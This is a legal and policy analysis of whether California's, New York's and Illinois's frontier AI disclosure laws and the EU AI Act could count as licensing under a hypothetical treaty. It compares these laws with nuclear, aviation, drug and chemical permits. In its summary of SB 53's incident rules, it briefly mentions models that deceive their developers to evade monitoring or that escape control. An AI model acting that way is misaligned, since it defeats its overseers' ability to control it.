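# Disclosure Laws for Frontier AI and a Treaty Duty to License: Whether One Can Count as the Other

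## The laws in force and the question a licensing treaty would put to them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Only a handful of companies build them. Since 2024 the European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws aimed at those companies, out of concern that the most capable models carry risks that other models do not, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that no person directs. The state laws require large developers to write and publish safety plans. The EU law requires them to assess and reduce risks and to notify the European Commission that a model exists. All four laws require developers to report serious incidents to a public authority.

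Under a licensing system, by contrast, an official reviews each proposed activity before it begins and may refuse it. Nuclear power plants operate under such a system, and in 2023 OpenAI openly advocated one for powerful AI models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. Legislators have mostly chosen disclosure instead, but several draft treaties would oblige member states to require advance approval for large training runs. If one of those drafts became binding, would the laws that California or the EU already has fulfil that duty?

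### Whom the laws cover

The three US states define a frontier model in nearly the same words. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a plain-text copy of the California statute, sets two conditions. The model must be a foundation model, meaning that its developer trained it on broad data, designed it for general output, and can adapt it to many different tasks. Its training must also have used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward, usually after a model has learned from text) as well as the original run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

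The unit is the FLOP, which here counts total operations rather than operations per second. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,000 years to reach 10^26. A hundred thousand such chips running at full rate would take just under twelve days. Real clusters run well below full rate, so a month is more realistic.

One reason to count arithmetic, when the worry is about what a model can do, is that training compute is a useful proxy for capability, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. Another is that a developer knows the number early. It has to rent or buy the chips, so it has a fair idea of the total before the run begins, whereas nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. California's statute reflects the same concern by requiring officials who review its definitions to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the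 law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Compute meets the first two criteria well, but outsiders can rarely check it because laboratories usually keep their totals secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, points out.

An early compute figure matters for licensing because a licence to train has to come before the training. The state definitions suit this better than one might expect. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to, and the compute that counts includes what the developer intends to use. A company therefore comes under the law when the training run starts, months before it has a product to sell.

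Compute is still not a measure of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends it only as a first filter. The paper argues that crossing a compute threshold should trigger notification and closer scrutiny, such as model evaluations, whose results should inform which precautions are appropriate. A licensing system could likewise use a threshold to determine who must apply for a license, without determining whether they get one.

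The US states add a test of size. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, and only large developers bear the heavier duties. California's legislature explained that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but conceded in the same findings that their models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation might then be necessary. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators shortly before the final votes, lists the threshold's rise from $100 million to $500 million among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

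A revenue threshold may be a sensible way to spare small firms paperwork, but it is an odd test for a duty to license. A start-up with billions in investment and no sales could begin a training run at ten times the compute threshold, and New York's filing duty for large developers would not apply. The start-up would owe the public a short transparency report when it released the model, after training had ended.

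The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump has since revoked. CSIS found that most of the state bills still use it as their reference point. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, which puts it in the Act's top tier for general-purpose models, with no revenue test.

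The tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds greatly changes how many models each covers. CSIS, using Epoch AI's estimates as of May 2026, counted three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between the two thresholds, so the European top tier held about six times as many models as the American definition. Companies rarely publish the underlying numbers, so these are outside estimates and the ratio is only approximate. The gap should also grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

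A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. As developers spend more on computing and get more for their money, a growing number of models cross it, including models well behind the frontier. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to handle the additional models or keep raising the threshold. Better training methods also let capable models stay below it. Governor Gavin Newsom of California raised this second problem in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so.

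Newsom's worry looks stronger now than it did then. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure includes reinforcement learning, as the state laws' count does, according to a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish relayed in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Those models therefore fall outside the American definition. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, even though it expects the change to bring in more of its own models than of most rivals'.

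The EU can adjust its threshold more easily than California can. The European AI Office, the Commission's unit for such models, can designate an individual model below 10^25 as a systemic risk. An earlier draft of SB 53 let California's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but legislators removed that power. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and the legislature will decide whether to act on them.

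The thresholds matter to a licensing treaty however it defines "license". If the treaty set its threshold at 10^25, the American laws would leave out every training run between that threshold and their own higher one, whatever powers they gave officials over larger runs.

### Four laws in two years

The laws arrived in quick succession, and their duties start in stages.

- **EU AI Act.** The EU adopted it in June 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026.
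- **California, SB 53.** Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on September 29, 2025, a date that Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, record. It took effect on January 1, 2026.
- **New York, RAISE Act.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.
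- **Illinois, SB 315.** Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, though Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's guide, puts the start of its safety-plan and audit duties a year later.

In early December 2026, only the European and Californian laws are in operation. Any account of the New York and Illinois laws relies on their text, because neither has been put into practice yet.

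The state laws resemble each other because legislators gave up the parts that went further. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and CSIS found no such provision in any of the newer state bills. The New York legislature originally passed a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have limited what a company could release, but it was not a licence, because the developer would have judged the risk itself and answered for that judgment afterwards. *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes how Hochul's amendment removed the ban and left a law about transparency and reporting. The amendment also required large developers to file a statement with the state before operating there.

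### How a treaty would reach a developer

Treaties bind states. A treaty clause ordinarily reaches a company that trains models in San Francisco only after the US government has turned the clause into domestic law and assigned an agency to apply it, a process lawyers call national implementation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each member state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention forbids the state itself to do, and to back the prohibition with criminal law. The United States did so by statute in 1998.

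Some legal systems let courts apply certain treaty clauses directly, without a statute. A duty to license could hardly work that way, because someone has to receive, judge and answer the applications, and a treaty alone does not provide a national office with the staff to do so.

Governments usually have some freedom over how they implement a treaty. They can pass a new act, extend an old one, or argue that their existing rules already do what the treaty requires. But the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main body of rules on how treaties operate, bars them from using shortcomings in their domestic law to justify failing to perform.

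The United States would find it harder than the EU to cite existing rules as compliance with the treaty. The US Constitution bars states from joining treaties, so the United States would be the party, and the federal government would have to rely on the statutes of three states to show compliance for all fifty. New York's statute applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. California's SB 53 has no such limit in its text, which, the Future of Privacy Forum notes, may leave it more exposed to a constitutional challenge over interstate commerce. The EU's AI Act applies in every member state, and the Commission alone enforces its duties on general-purpose models.

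No treaty in force requires any state to license frontier AI. If one did, could the United States, or the EU and its members, count their existing laws as compliance? The question is hypothetical for now, but negotiators would face it early, because a government that can comply through existing law gives up much less by signing.

The usual argument that these disclosure laws cannot count as licensing is that they let no regulator refuse or condition development. That may be right about most of what the laws contain, but it needs testing against at least two provisions. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate, "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and payment of its share of the office's costs. Illinois has nearly the same rule. This has the form of a licence, since the activity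 is unlawful until the developer has filed and paid, but whether it works as one depends on whether the office may reject the filing. In the European Union, the Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that is already on the market, even though it had no chance to approve the model beforehand.

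## What separates a licence from disclosure, notification and registration

Whether New York's filing rule is a licence depends on what the word means, and American law defines it broadly. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, defines a license to include a "permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter, membership, statutory exemption or other form of permission". If a federal agency kept New York's register, an entry on it would count as a license. A broad definition makes sense in a statute meant to protect people from arbitrary treatment by agencies, since losing a place on a register can hurt a company as much as losing a permit. It works much less well in a treaty if the drafters want an official to be able to keep a dangerous training run from starting.

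### Five elements of a licence

A narrower test looks for the features that allow an official to say no. US law on nuclear reactors has all five.

- The activity is unlawful by default. The section of the U.S. Code headed *License required* forbids anyone in the country, with one exception, to manufacture, possess or use a reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).
- An official decision about the individual applicant lifts the ban. A rule that lets anyone proceed who meets a published standard contains no such decision, however strict the standard.
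- The decision comes before the activity.
- The authority may refuse on substantive grounds, meaning because of what the applicant proposes to do and how safely. The power to send back a form with a page missing is not enough.
- The authority may attach conditions, and may later suspend or revoke the permission. Reactor licences carry technical conditions on how the plant is set up as well as administrative ones, according to GAIN's *Frequently Asked Regulatory Questions*, a guide from a US government programme for nuclear developers.

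The power to refuse matters most, because without it the application is only a formality. The power to revoke is less essential, since an authority that could refuse but never revoke would still be issuing licences. But that arrangement would suit AI poorly, because new behaviours can surface long after a model's release, as Salvador (2024) points out in *Certified Safe*, a detailed proposal for licensing frontier models on the pattern of aircraft certification.

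A useful test in doubtful cases is what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under a licensing law the activity stays unlawful, so a slow or understaffed regulator delays developers. Under any weaker arrangement the activity goes ahead, and the public bears the risk if the regulator hasn't read the developer's filings.

### The weaker forms

| Form | Unlawful by default? | Individual official decision? | Before the activity? | Refusal on substance? | Conditions, suspension or revocation? |
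|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | No | No | No | No | No |
| Notification | At most until the developer gives notice | No | Sometimes | No | No |
| Registration | Yes | In form only | Yes | No | Usually only for a lapsed filing |
| Notice-and-wait | Yes, for a set period | Only if the authority acts | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Stop power | No | Yes, to halt the activity | No | Only after it has begun | Yes |
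| Licence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A developer that fails to publish a safety plan required by a disclosure law breaks that law, but its training run remains lawful. Advance notification adds a little more control because an official learns of the run in time to react, but the official still needs a power from another law to act.

The stop power is hard to rank because it lacks the ban and the prior decision, yet lets an official act on substance, with evidence from a finished model instead of a plan. Salvador argues that a regulator able to force recalls would in effect control launches too, making it "an approval regulator in all but name". The argument has some merit, since no company wants to launch a product it expects to have to withdraw.

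But the argument works only if the regulator knows enough on launch day to make the threat credible, and if a recall undoes the harm. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model), nobody can recall the copies. The burden of proof usually differs too. A licence applicant has to persuade the official that the product is safe, while an official who wants a recall has to show that it is dangerous. Salvador's own example is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which grounded Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft in early 2024 until it could inspect them. The FAA has that power in addition to its power to certify aircraft.

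### Hard cases from other fields

Reactor licensing clearly passes the test, but it shows how much the result depends on which activity the licence covers. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the original two-step process, in which a company first applies for a construction permit. Staff check whether the application contains enough information to review, then examine the site, the design, the emergency plans and how the plant would respond to hypothetical accidents. An independent committee of experts gives its own advice, and the law requires a public hearing. A register involves only the completeness check, while a licence adds the staff's examination, the independent advice and the hearing.

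The construction permit allows the company to build the plant but not to run it (Lochbaum, *Nuclear Licensing*, 2014). Running it requires a separate operating licence, which a company could be refused after spending heavily on construction. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, says this worry led to the alternative process. Since 1989, companies have been able to apply for a combined licence that covers both stages and specifies the tests the finished plant must pass. The NRC must still verify the results before it authorizes operation, but it checks them only against criteria it fixed before construction.

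A frontier developer would have the same worry if it needed one approval to train a model and another to release it, and it might well ask for the same bargain. The criteria would be harder to write, because engineers know what a working reactor should do, while a new model is tested partly to find out what it can do.

Under this test, a permission can be a licence however quickly it is granted. In October 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finalized a rule meant to complete most contested hearings in about a year and the simplest in about six months, without changing the standards that applicants must meet, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). A second rule, according to its text, lets applicants for commercial reactors draw on approvals that the Department of Energy or the Department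 of War has already given to a demonstration reactor of the same design. Permission to build a reactor remains a licence under both rules because the NRC still makes the decision and can refuse.

Under the U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates* (2019), the head of the FAA "shall issue" a type certificate, the approval of an aircraft's design, once certain findings have been made. This wording raises a doubt about whether the FAA can refuse, because it sounds like a permit that an office must give to anyone who files correctly. Some permits do work that way. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, which many US states have adopted, the official who receives a new company's founding documents has a purely "ministerial" duty to file them if they meet the statute's requirements, whatever the merits of the business.

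The company registrar must register a company when the papers are in order, whereas the FAA must issue a type certificate when it finds, after investigating and testing, that the aircraft is properly designed, performs properly and meets minimum safety standards. The FAA can therefore refuse an unsafe aircraft even though it must approve a safe one, so type certification passes the test. It would fail under a stricter definition, on which licensing requires discretion to refuse even an applicant who meets every published standard. That definition seems too strict, since it would exclude the system on which Salvador models a licence for AI.

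Some permits are harder to classify than those for an aircraft or a company. Suppose a developer must file a description of how it will prevent the theft of its model. The rule is a registration if the office may only check that the description is there. But if the office may send back a description it finds inadequate, it is judging substance, even if the statute calls this a completeness check.

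Aviation also shows how a licence can lose substance when the regulator relies on the manufacturer's judgment, even though the decision is still official in law. The FAA approves the design, the factory and each aircraft separately, and it issues directives to correct unsafe conditions found later, as a National Academies report on the agency explains. A factory's certificate normally lasts until the holder surrenders it or the agency suspends or revokes it, according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*. But since 2013 the FAA has also been able to certify a company to vouch for its own products' compliance, and to rely on what that company certifies.

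A rule's name does not show how strong it is. US laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must "register" with the government under the Federal Select Agent Program, but this registration is in effect a licence, because the government can deny, suspend or revoke it on security and safety grounds. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek et al., 2023), an early and influential case for regulating frontier models, cites the programme as a precedent for approval at the development stage, noting its security risk assessments and inspections.

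### When silence counts as permission

Drug trials are the hardest case to classify. A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application. The application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011). The FDA can clear the trial sooner. Investigators may not give the drug to anyone until the application takes effect, according to a January 2025 text of the same rule.

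Under the FDA's rules for new drug trials, a trial is unlawful by default, review comes before it starts, and the FDA can object on substance and halt a trial already under way. The only feature of a licence missing is an individual decision, because the ban lifts automatically after a set period if the agency stays silent. In *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, its 1987 explanation of these rules, the FDA wrote that studies may begin 30 days after it "is given notice".

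The regulations are looser than Salvador's description of the arrangement as approval of each phase of testing. Once the application is in effect, a later section of the Code of Federal Regulations lets a company start a new study as soon as it has sent the plan to the FDA and an ethics board has approved it, in either order. The company has to notify the FDA of the study but doesn't need the agency's approval. Trials that qualify for an exception from informed consent, as some emergency research does, do need the FDA's prior written authorization under the Code, so they require a licence in the full sense.

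A 30-day wait is arguably as good as a licence if the office reads every application in time. The office might manage that with a handful of frontier training runs a year, but this becomes doubtful if the number of models grows as fast as Kumar and Manning forecast. Any run it didn't review in time would be approved by default.

Congress has twice replaced a rule that let companies proceed unless an agency objected with one that required the agency's approval. The drug law of 1938, for example, gave the FDA 60 days to stop a new drug from going on sale, and if the agency did not act, the company could sell it. Under that rule, the FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete. The drug caused birth defects in the countries that had allowed it. In 1962 Congress barred the sale of a new drug until the FDA approved it,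 gave the agency 180 days for its review, and required evidence from trials that the drug was safe and worked.

Chemical law changed in the same way much later. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. Originally, the company could start if the EPA had not acted by the end of the review period. Since Congress amended the act in 2016, the company must wait until the EPA makes a finding on the chemical's risks, even if the agency misses its deadline. The agency can also prohibit or restrict production by order. The law still calls the filing a notice, but the system now has every element of a licence for the company that files. Once the chemical is on the EPA's inventory, other companies can generally make it without filing a notice, so the agency may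 never make a decision about them.

### What a licence for AI could cover

Anderljung and colleagues note that a government could license either an activity or the entity that carries it out. For frontier AI, it could license at least five things: the firm, the data centre, the training run, internal use of the finished model, and its release. A regulator that approves one of these has decided little about the others.

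A licence for the firm works like a banking licence. The supervisor makes one decision, which it can revoke, and that decision covers everything the firm does afterwards. This takes little administration, but no official reviews a particular training run unless the licence conditions require it. A firm licence alone would not satisfy a treaty that required approval for each large run.

Licensing data centres would reach developers who rent their chips as well as those who own them. Salvador proposes certifying a site up to a given security level, based on how capable an attacker it could withstand. Officials would learn a good deal about how well the site protects models, but not much about what the models could do. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a study of institutions that governments could build around computing power, Belfield (2024) suggests letting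 companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they submit to oversight. Governments could then enforce a licence for the firm by controlling its supply of chips.

The most familiar kind of licence applies at release, much as drugs need approval before sale. But a licence for release does not control development. Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons why this matters. Someone may steal or leak a model before its release. Developers already let staff and paid testers use models at a smaller scale, which blurs the line between developing a model and deploying it. And a company may never release some models, instead using them to produce intellectual property that it sells in another form. In all three cases, a model could do serious harm without an official ever deciding whether to permit its release.

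For these reasons, Anderljung and colleagues treat a development licence as a possible complement to a licence for wide deployment. The development licence might require its holder to protect models from theft and assess risks before each new training run. But they also wrote in 2023 that licensing the systems of that time could impose burdens out of proportion to the risks.

In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how approval rules would fare under US law, Mark and Scher (2025) place approval gates on training, the release of weights, and access through an API (which lets customers use a model while the developer keeps the weights). Separating the two kinds of release makes sense, because only API access can be withdrawn. Their list has no separate gate for internal use, so a company with permission to train could use the finished model for its own work indefinitely unless the training approval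 set conditions on internal use.

Salvador's scheme is the most detailed. A developer first files a notification of how much computing power it plans to use. Above 10^26 FLOP, it then needs a Training Authorization. The application covers the model's design and data, a timetable, safety measures, data-centre security, and forecasts of the model's capabilities at set points during training. A board of officials and independent experts decides whether training may begin.

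During the run, the developer tests saved intermediate versions of the model against the forecasts. If a model matched the best in the world a third of the way through and was still improving fast, the board could pause training. Meanwhile, the regulator and the developer draw up the requirements for deployment, and the developer must show after training that the model meets them. Deployment includes use by the developer's own staff, though Salvador lists covert internal use among the main enforcement problems. The scheme could start with approval before release and add approval before training once models become likelier targets for theft.

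The comparison with aircraft is weakest for approval before training. The FAA can test a prototype before it lets a factory mass-produce the plane. A trained model is both the prototype and the product, so an official deciding whether to allow the training run has nothing to test. The official would have to base a refusal on poor security, weak safeguards or unconvincing forecasts, and Salvador concedes that the forecasting methods may miss capabilities that emerge suddenly. These are substantive grounds, but the refusal would rest on predictions, so a developer could dispute it more easily than an aircraft maker whose prototype had failed a flight test.

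Belfield would move towards licensing gradually. Developers would first notify the government of planned runs, then submit a structured argument that each run is acceptably safe, and might eventually need approval in advance, as some rocket launches and high-risk biological experiments already do. The safety arguments would give officials much of the information that a licensing office needs, but officials could not refuse a run until a legislature or a regulator made approval mandatory.

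## California, New York and Illinois: duties to publish, report and register

Under California's SB 53, officials receive some of the information a licensing office would need, but the law gives them no decision to make with it. New York and Illinois adopted much of California's model. New York also requires large developers to file a statement before they operate, and Illinois requires yearly independent audits. New York's filing rule is the closest thing to a licence in the three laws.

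### What California requires, in order

The main duty concerns the frontier AI framework, which is the developer's safety plan. Under the statute, as AGORA reproduces it, a large frontier developer must write the plan, publish it on its website, carry it out and comply with it. The plan must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The plan must also describe how the company reviews those safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, a decision that stays with the company.

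"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

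By the day it releases a model, the developer must also publish a transparency report on its website. A smaller frontier developer's report can be very short, with little more than a contact channel, the release date, the languages and types of output, and the intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and explain the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may put all this in the "system card" that companies often publish with a new model. It may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes and justifies the redactions where it safely can and keeps the full text for five years.

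The state may first learn about a model's risks on the day the public can use it. If the company never releases the model, no transparency report is due, because the statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party.

SB 53 separately requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster-response agency, a summary every three months of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. The developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. They are the only documents under SB 53 from which an official could regularly learn about a model before its release, but the office has no power to act on them.

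Incident reports go to the same office. A frontier developer of any size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most incidents on the statutory list involve harm that has already happened: death or injury resulting from a theft of weights or a loss of control, or damage on the catastrophic scale. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

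The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that breaks any of these duties, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum per violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The act has no rule for counting violations, and one episode might involve several.

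The penalty clause applies only to large developers, even though smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents. A start-up that released a frontier model without a transparency report would break the law but owe nothing under that clause. California's general unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices of all kinds, might apply instead.

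### Enforcing a standard the developer wrote

Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release any model that could give real help with a biological weapon until certain safeguards are working. If it releases such a model without the safeguards, the Attorney General can sue. Does that make the promise a condition like those in a reactor licence?

Under California's law, a developer's framework resembles a licence condition in that it is binding and specific to that developer. But a licence condition is set by an authority that can withhold permission from a developer that doesn't accept it. No Californian official approves a framework, and no permission depends on its quality. A company that breaks its framework may have to pay a penalty, but it doesn't lose the right to train or sell models.

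The difference matters most when a developer wants to change the terms. A reactor operator needs the NRC's agreement to alter a technical condition in its licence, whereas a frontier developer can rewrite its own framework without anyone's consent and then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The developer would be wise to make the change before doing anything that breaks the old commitment.

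This arrangement also rewards vagueness. A court would have little basis for finding that a company broke a promise of "appropriate mitigations", but the Attorney General can check whether a company met a security standard or acted on a capability threshold that it named in its plan. The statute also sets no minimum standard for what a company must promise. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that neither state's law explicitly requires any specific test. The Attorney General could argue that an empty plan is not a "compliant document", because the plan has to describe the company's approach to each of the ten topics. That argument would work better against a plan that skipped a topic than against one that described a weak approach to it.

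There is still a reasonable case for the design. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. California's legislature also found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. A duty to follow those frameworks makes it harder for developers to quietly drop a commitment when a competitor gets ahead.

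SB 53 also makes it more likely that someone will notice a danger or a violation. It protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report one to the Attorney General, and it lets courts issue injunctions on their behalf. These are the only injunctions the act itself provides for, and they protect the employee's position but don't stop the model.

SB 53 is closer to consumer-protection law than to licensing. American regulators have long punished companies for breaking their own published privacy policies, without approving those policies first. SB 53 goes further by requiring companies to have a policy and listing what it must cover. But the framework is not a licence condition, because the company writes it, can change it without approval, and can keep operating after a breach.

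### What New York changed

Most of New York's RAISE Act is California's text with small edits. SB 53 requires a developer to describe in its framework how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Gluck doubts that the change of verb matters much in practice. The phrase "in detail" could matter more, because it gives the Attorney General an argument against vague plans that is not available under California's text.

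The more important differences are in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amendment that replaced the act's original version.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has grounds for a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred |
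| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the office agrees to |
| Filing before operating | None | Disclosure statement and a share of the office's costs |
| Rulemaking | Mainly to accept equivalent federal incident rules | Rules to implement the act, and extra reporting or publication duties |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
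| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |

New York copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, which limits the importance of its shorter reporting deadline (72 hours, compared with California's 15 days). Neither state requires a report of an event that falls outside the definition.

The choice of agency may matter more in the long run. New York's Department of Financial Services charters banks and licenses insurers, so its staff know how to examine applicants and reject them. California's Office of Emergency Services does nothing comparable. If New York decided to license frontier developers, it would already have an office for them in a department that issues licenses, funded by the companies the office oversees. But the department's power to refuse a bank comes from banking law, and its new AI office has only the powers in the RAISE Act.

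### Section 1428 and the test for a licence

Section 1428 of the General Business Law, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model "in whole or in part" in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. This rule has two of the five elements of a licence.

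Section 1428 makes the activity unlawful by default and applies before the activity begins. On both points it is broader than many licences. A drug maker, for example, needs approval to sell a product, but section 1428 covers development and operation as well as release. A company that trained a model in New York only for its own use would still have to file.

Under the rule, no official makes an individual decision. The ban lifts once the developer files the statement and pays. The section contains no step at which the office approves, accepts or acknowledges the statement, so the developer could lawfully proceed even if the office did nothing after receiving it.

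The section also gives no ground on which the office could refuse a complete filing. Refusal would make little sense, because the developer only has to give its names and addresses, list its major owners, and name three people whom officials can contact. None of this describes a model, and the office could not learn from it whether the developer was about to start a training run, however large.

The filing also covers the company rather than a particular model. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if a model changes ownership or the reported information changes materially. Starting a new training run does not require a new filing, so a company that filed in January 2027 could train several generations of models before its next statement was due.

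The text of section 1428 gives little support for reading it as close to a licence. Someone could argue that, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", the office may demand a description of safety measures and treat a poor description as no filing at all. However, the section penalizes failing to file, filing false information and failing to pay, but has no penalty for bad safety measures that are described truthfully. If the office rejected a complete statement, the developer could bring an Article 78 proceeding, in which a New York court can order an agency to perform a duty that involves no discretion, and would probably win.

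The office also cannot attach conditions, or suspend or revoke permission. After notice and a hearing, it can charge a developer $1,000 for each day without a proper filing, plus any share of costs the developer owes. A full year would cost $365,000, about what a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every six and a half hours. The developer might also face other penalties. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, counts a missing disclosure statement among the violations for which the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

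The drafting is also loose. The ban applies to a large frontier developer with a "frontier model", while the daily penalty applies to any person who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", which the act does not define. A court would probably read the two provisions together, but a company with good lawyers would raise the mismatch.

Gluck calls the scheme "registration-style", which seems right. The ban makes section 1428 stronger than a duty to notify, but the section doesn't require a licence, because a developer can always comply by filling in the form and paying.

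The ban is also limited by geography. A company could train a model entirely in Texas without filing. It would have to file before offering the model to New Yorkers, and few companies would give up that market, but by then the training run would be over. The draft treaties would require a state to approve the run in advance.

### Injunctions and rules

A court order could stop a model even where an agency cannot. Gluck's comparison lists "injunctive or declaratory relief" among the Attorney General's remedies under section 1427. But the final text, codified in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), allows a civil action for money penalties and doesn't include injunctive or declaratory relief.

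The Attorney General may be able to get an injunction by another route. Section 1424, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) reproduces it, preserves rights and remedies under existing law. One such law, section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegality in business. The Attorney General could plausibly use it against a large developer that kept operating without a disclosure statement. But the injunction would end once the company filed and paid, so it could enforce the registration requirement without making registration depend on a judgment about safety.

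Lawyers disagree about how much room the new office has to add such a judgment by regulation. The law firm Alston & Bird says the department's task is to issue rules and set standards for the safety of frontier models, as well as for transparency and incident reporting. If that is correct, the office might be able to require particular safeguards.

The text is narrower. Section 1429, in the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), authorizes rules "to implement the provisions of this article". It also lets the office consider additional "reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, such as providing information after an incident or sending frameworks to the office. Safety appears as a reason to require more information, but the section gives no express power to set safety standards, forbid a release or make a filing conditional on either.

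New York courts have also been wary of agencies making policy that the legislature has not made. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because lawmakers had tried and failed to agree on any. A release standard from the AI office would face a stronger objection, since the legislature passed a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and then repealed it.

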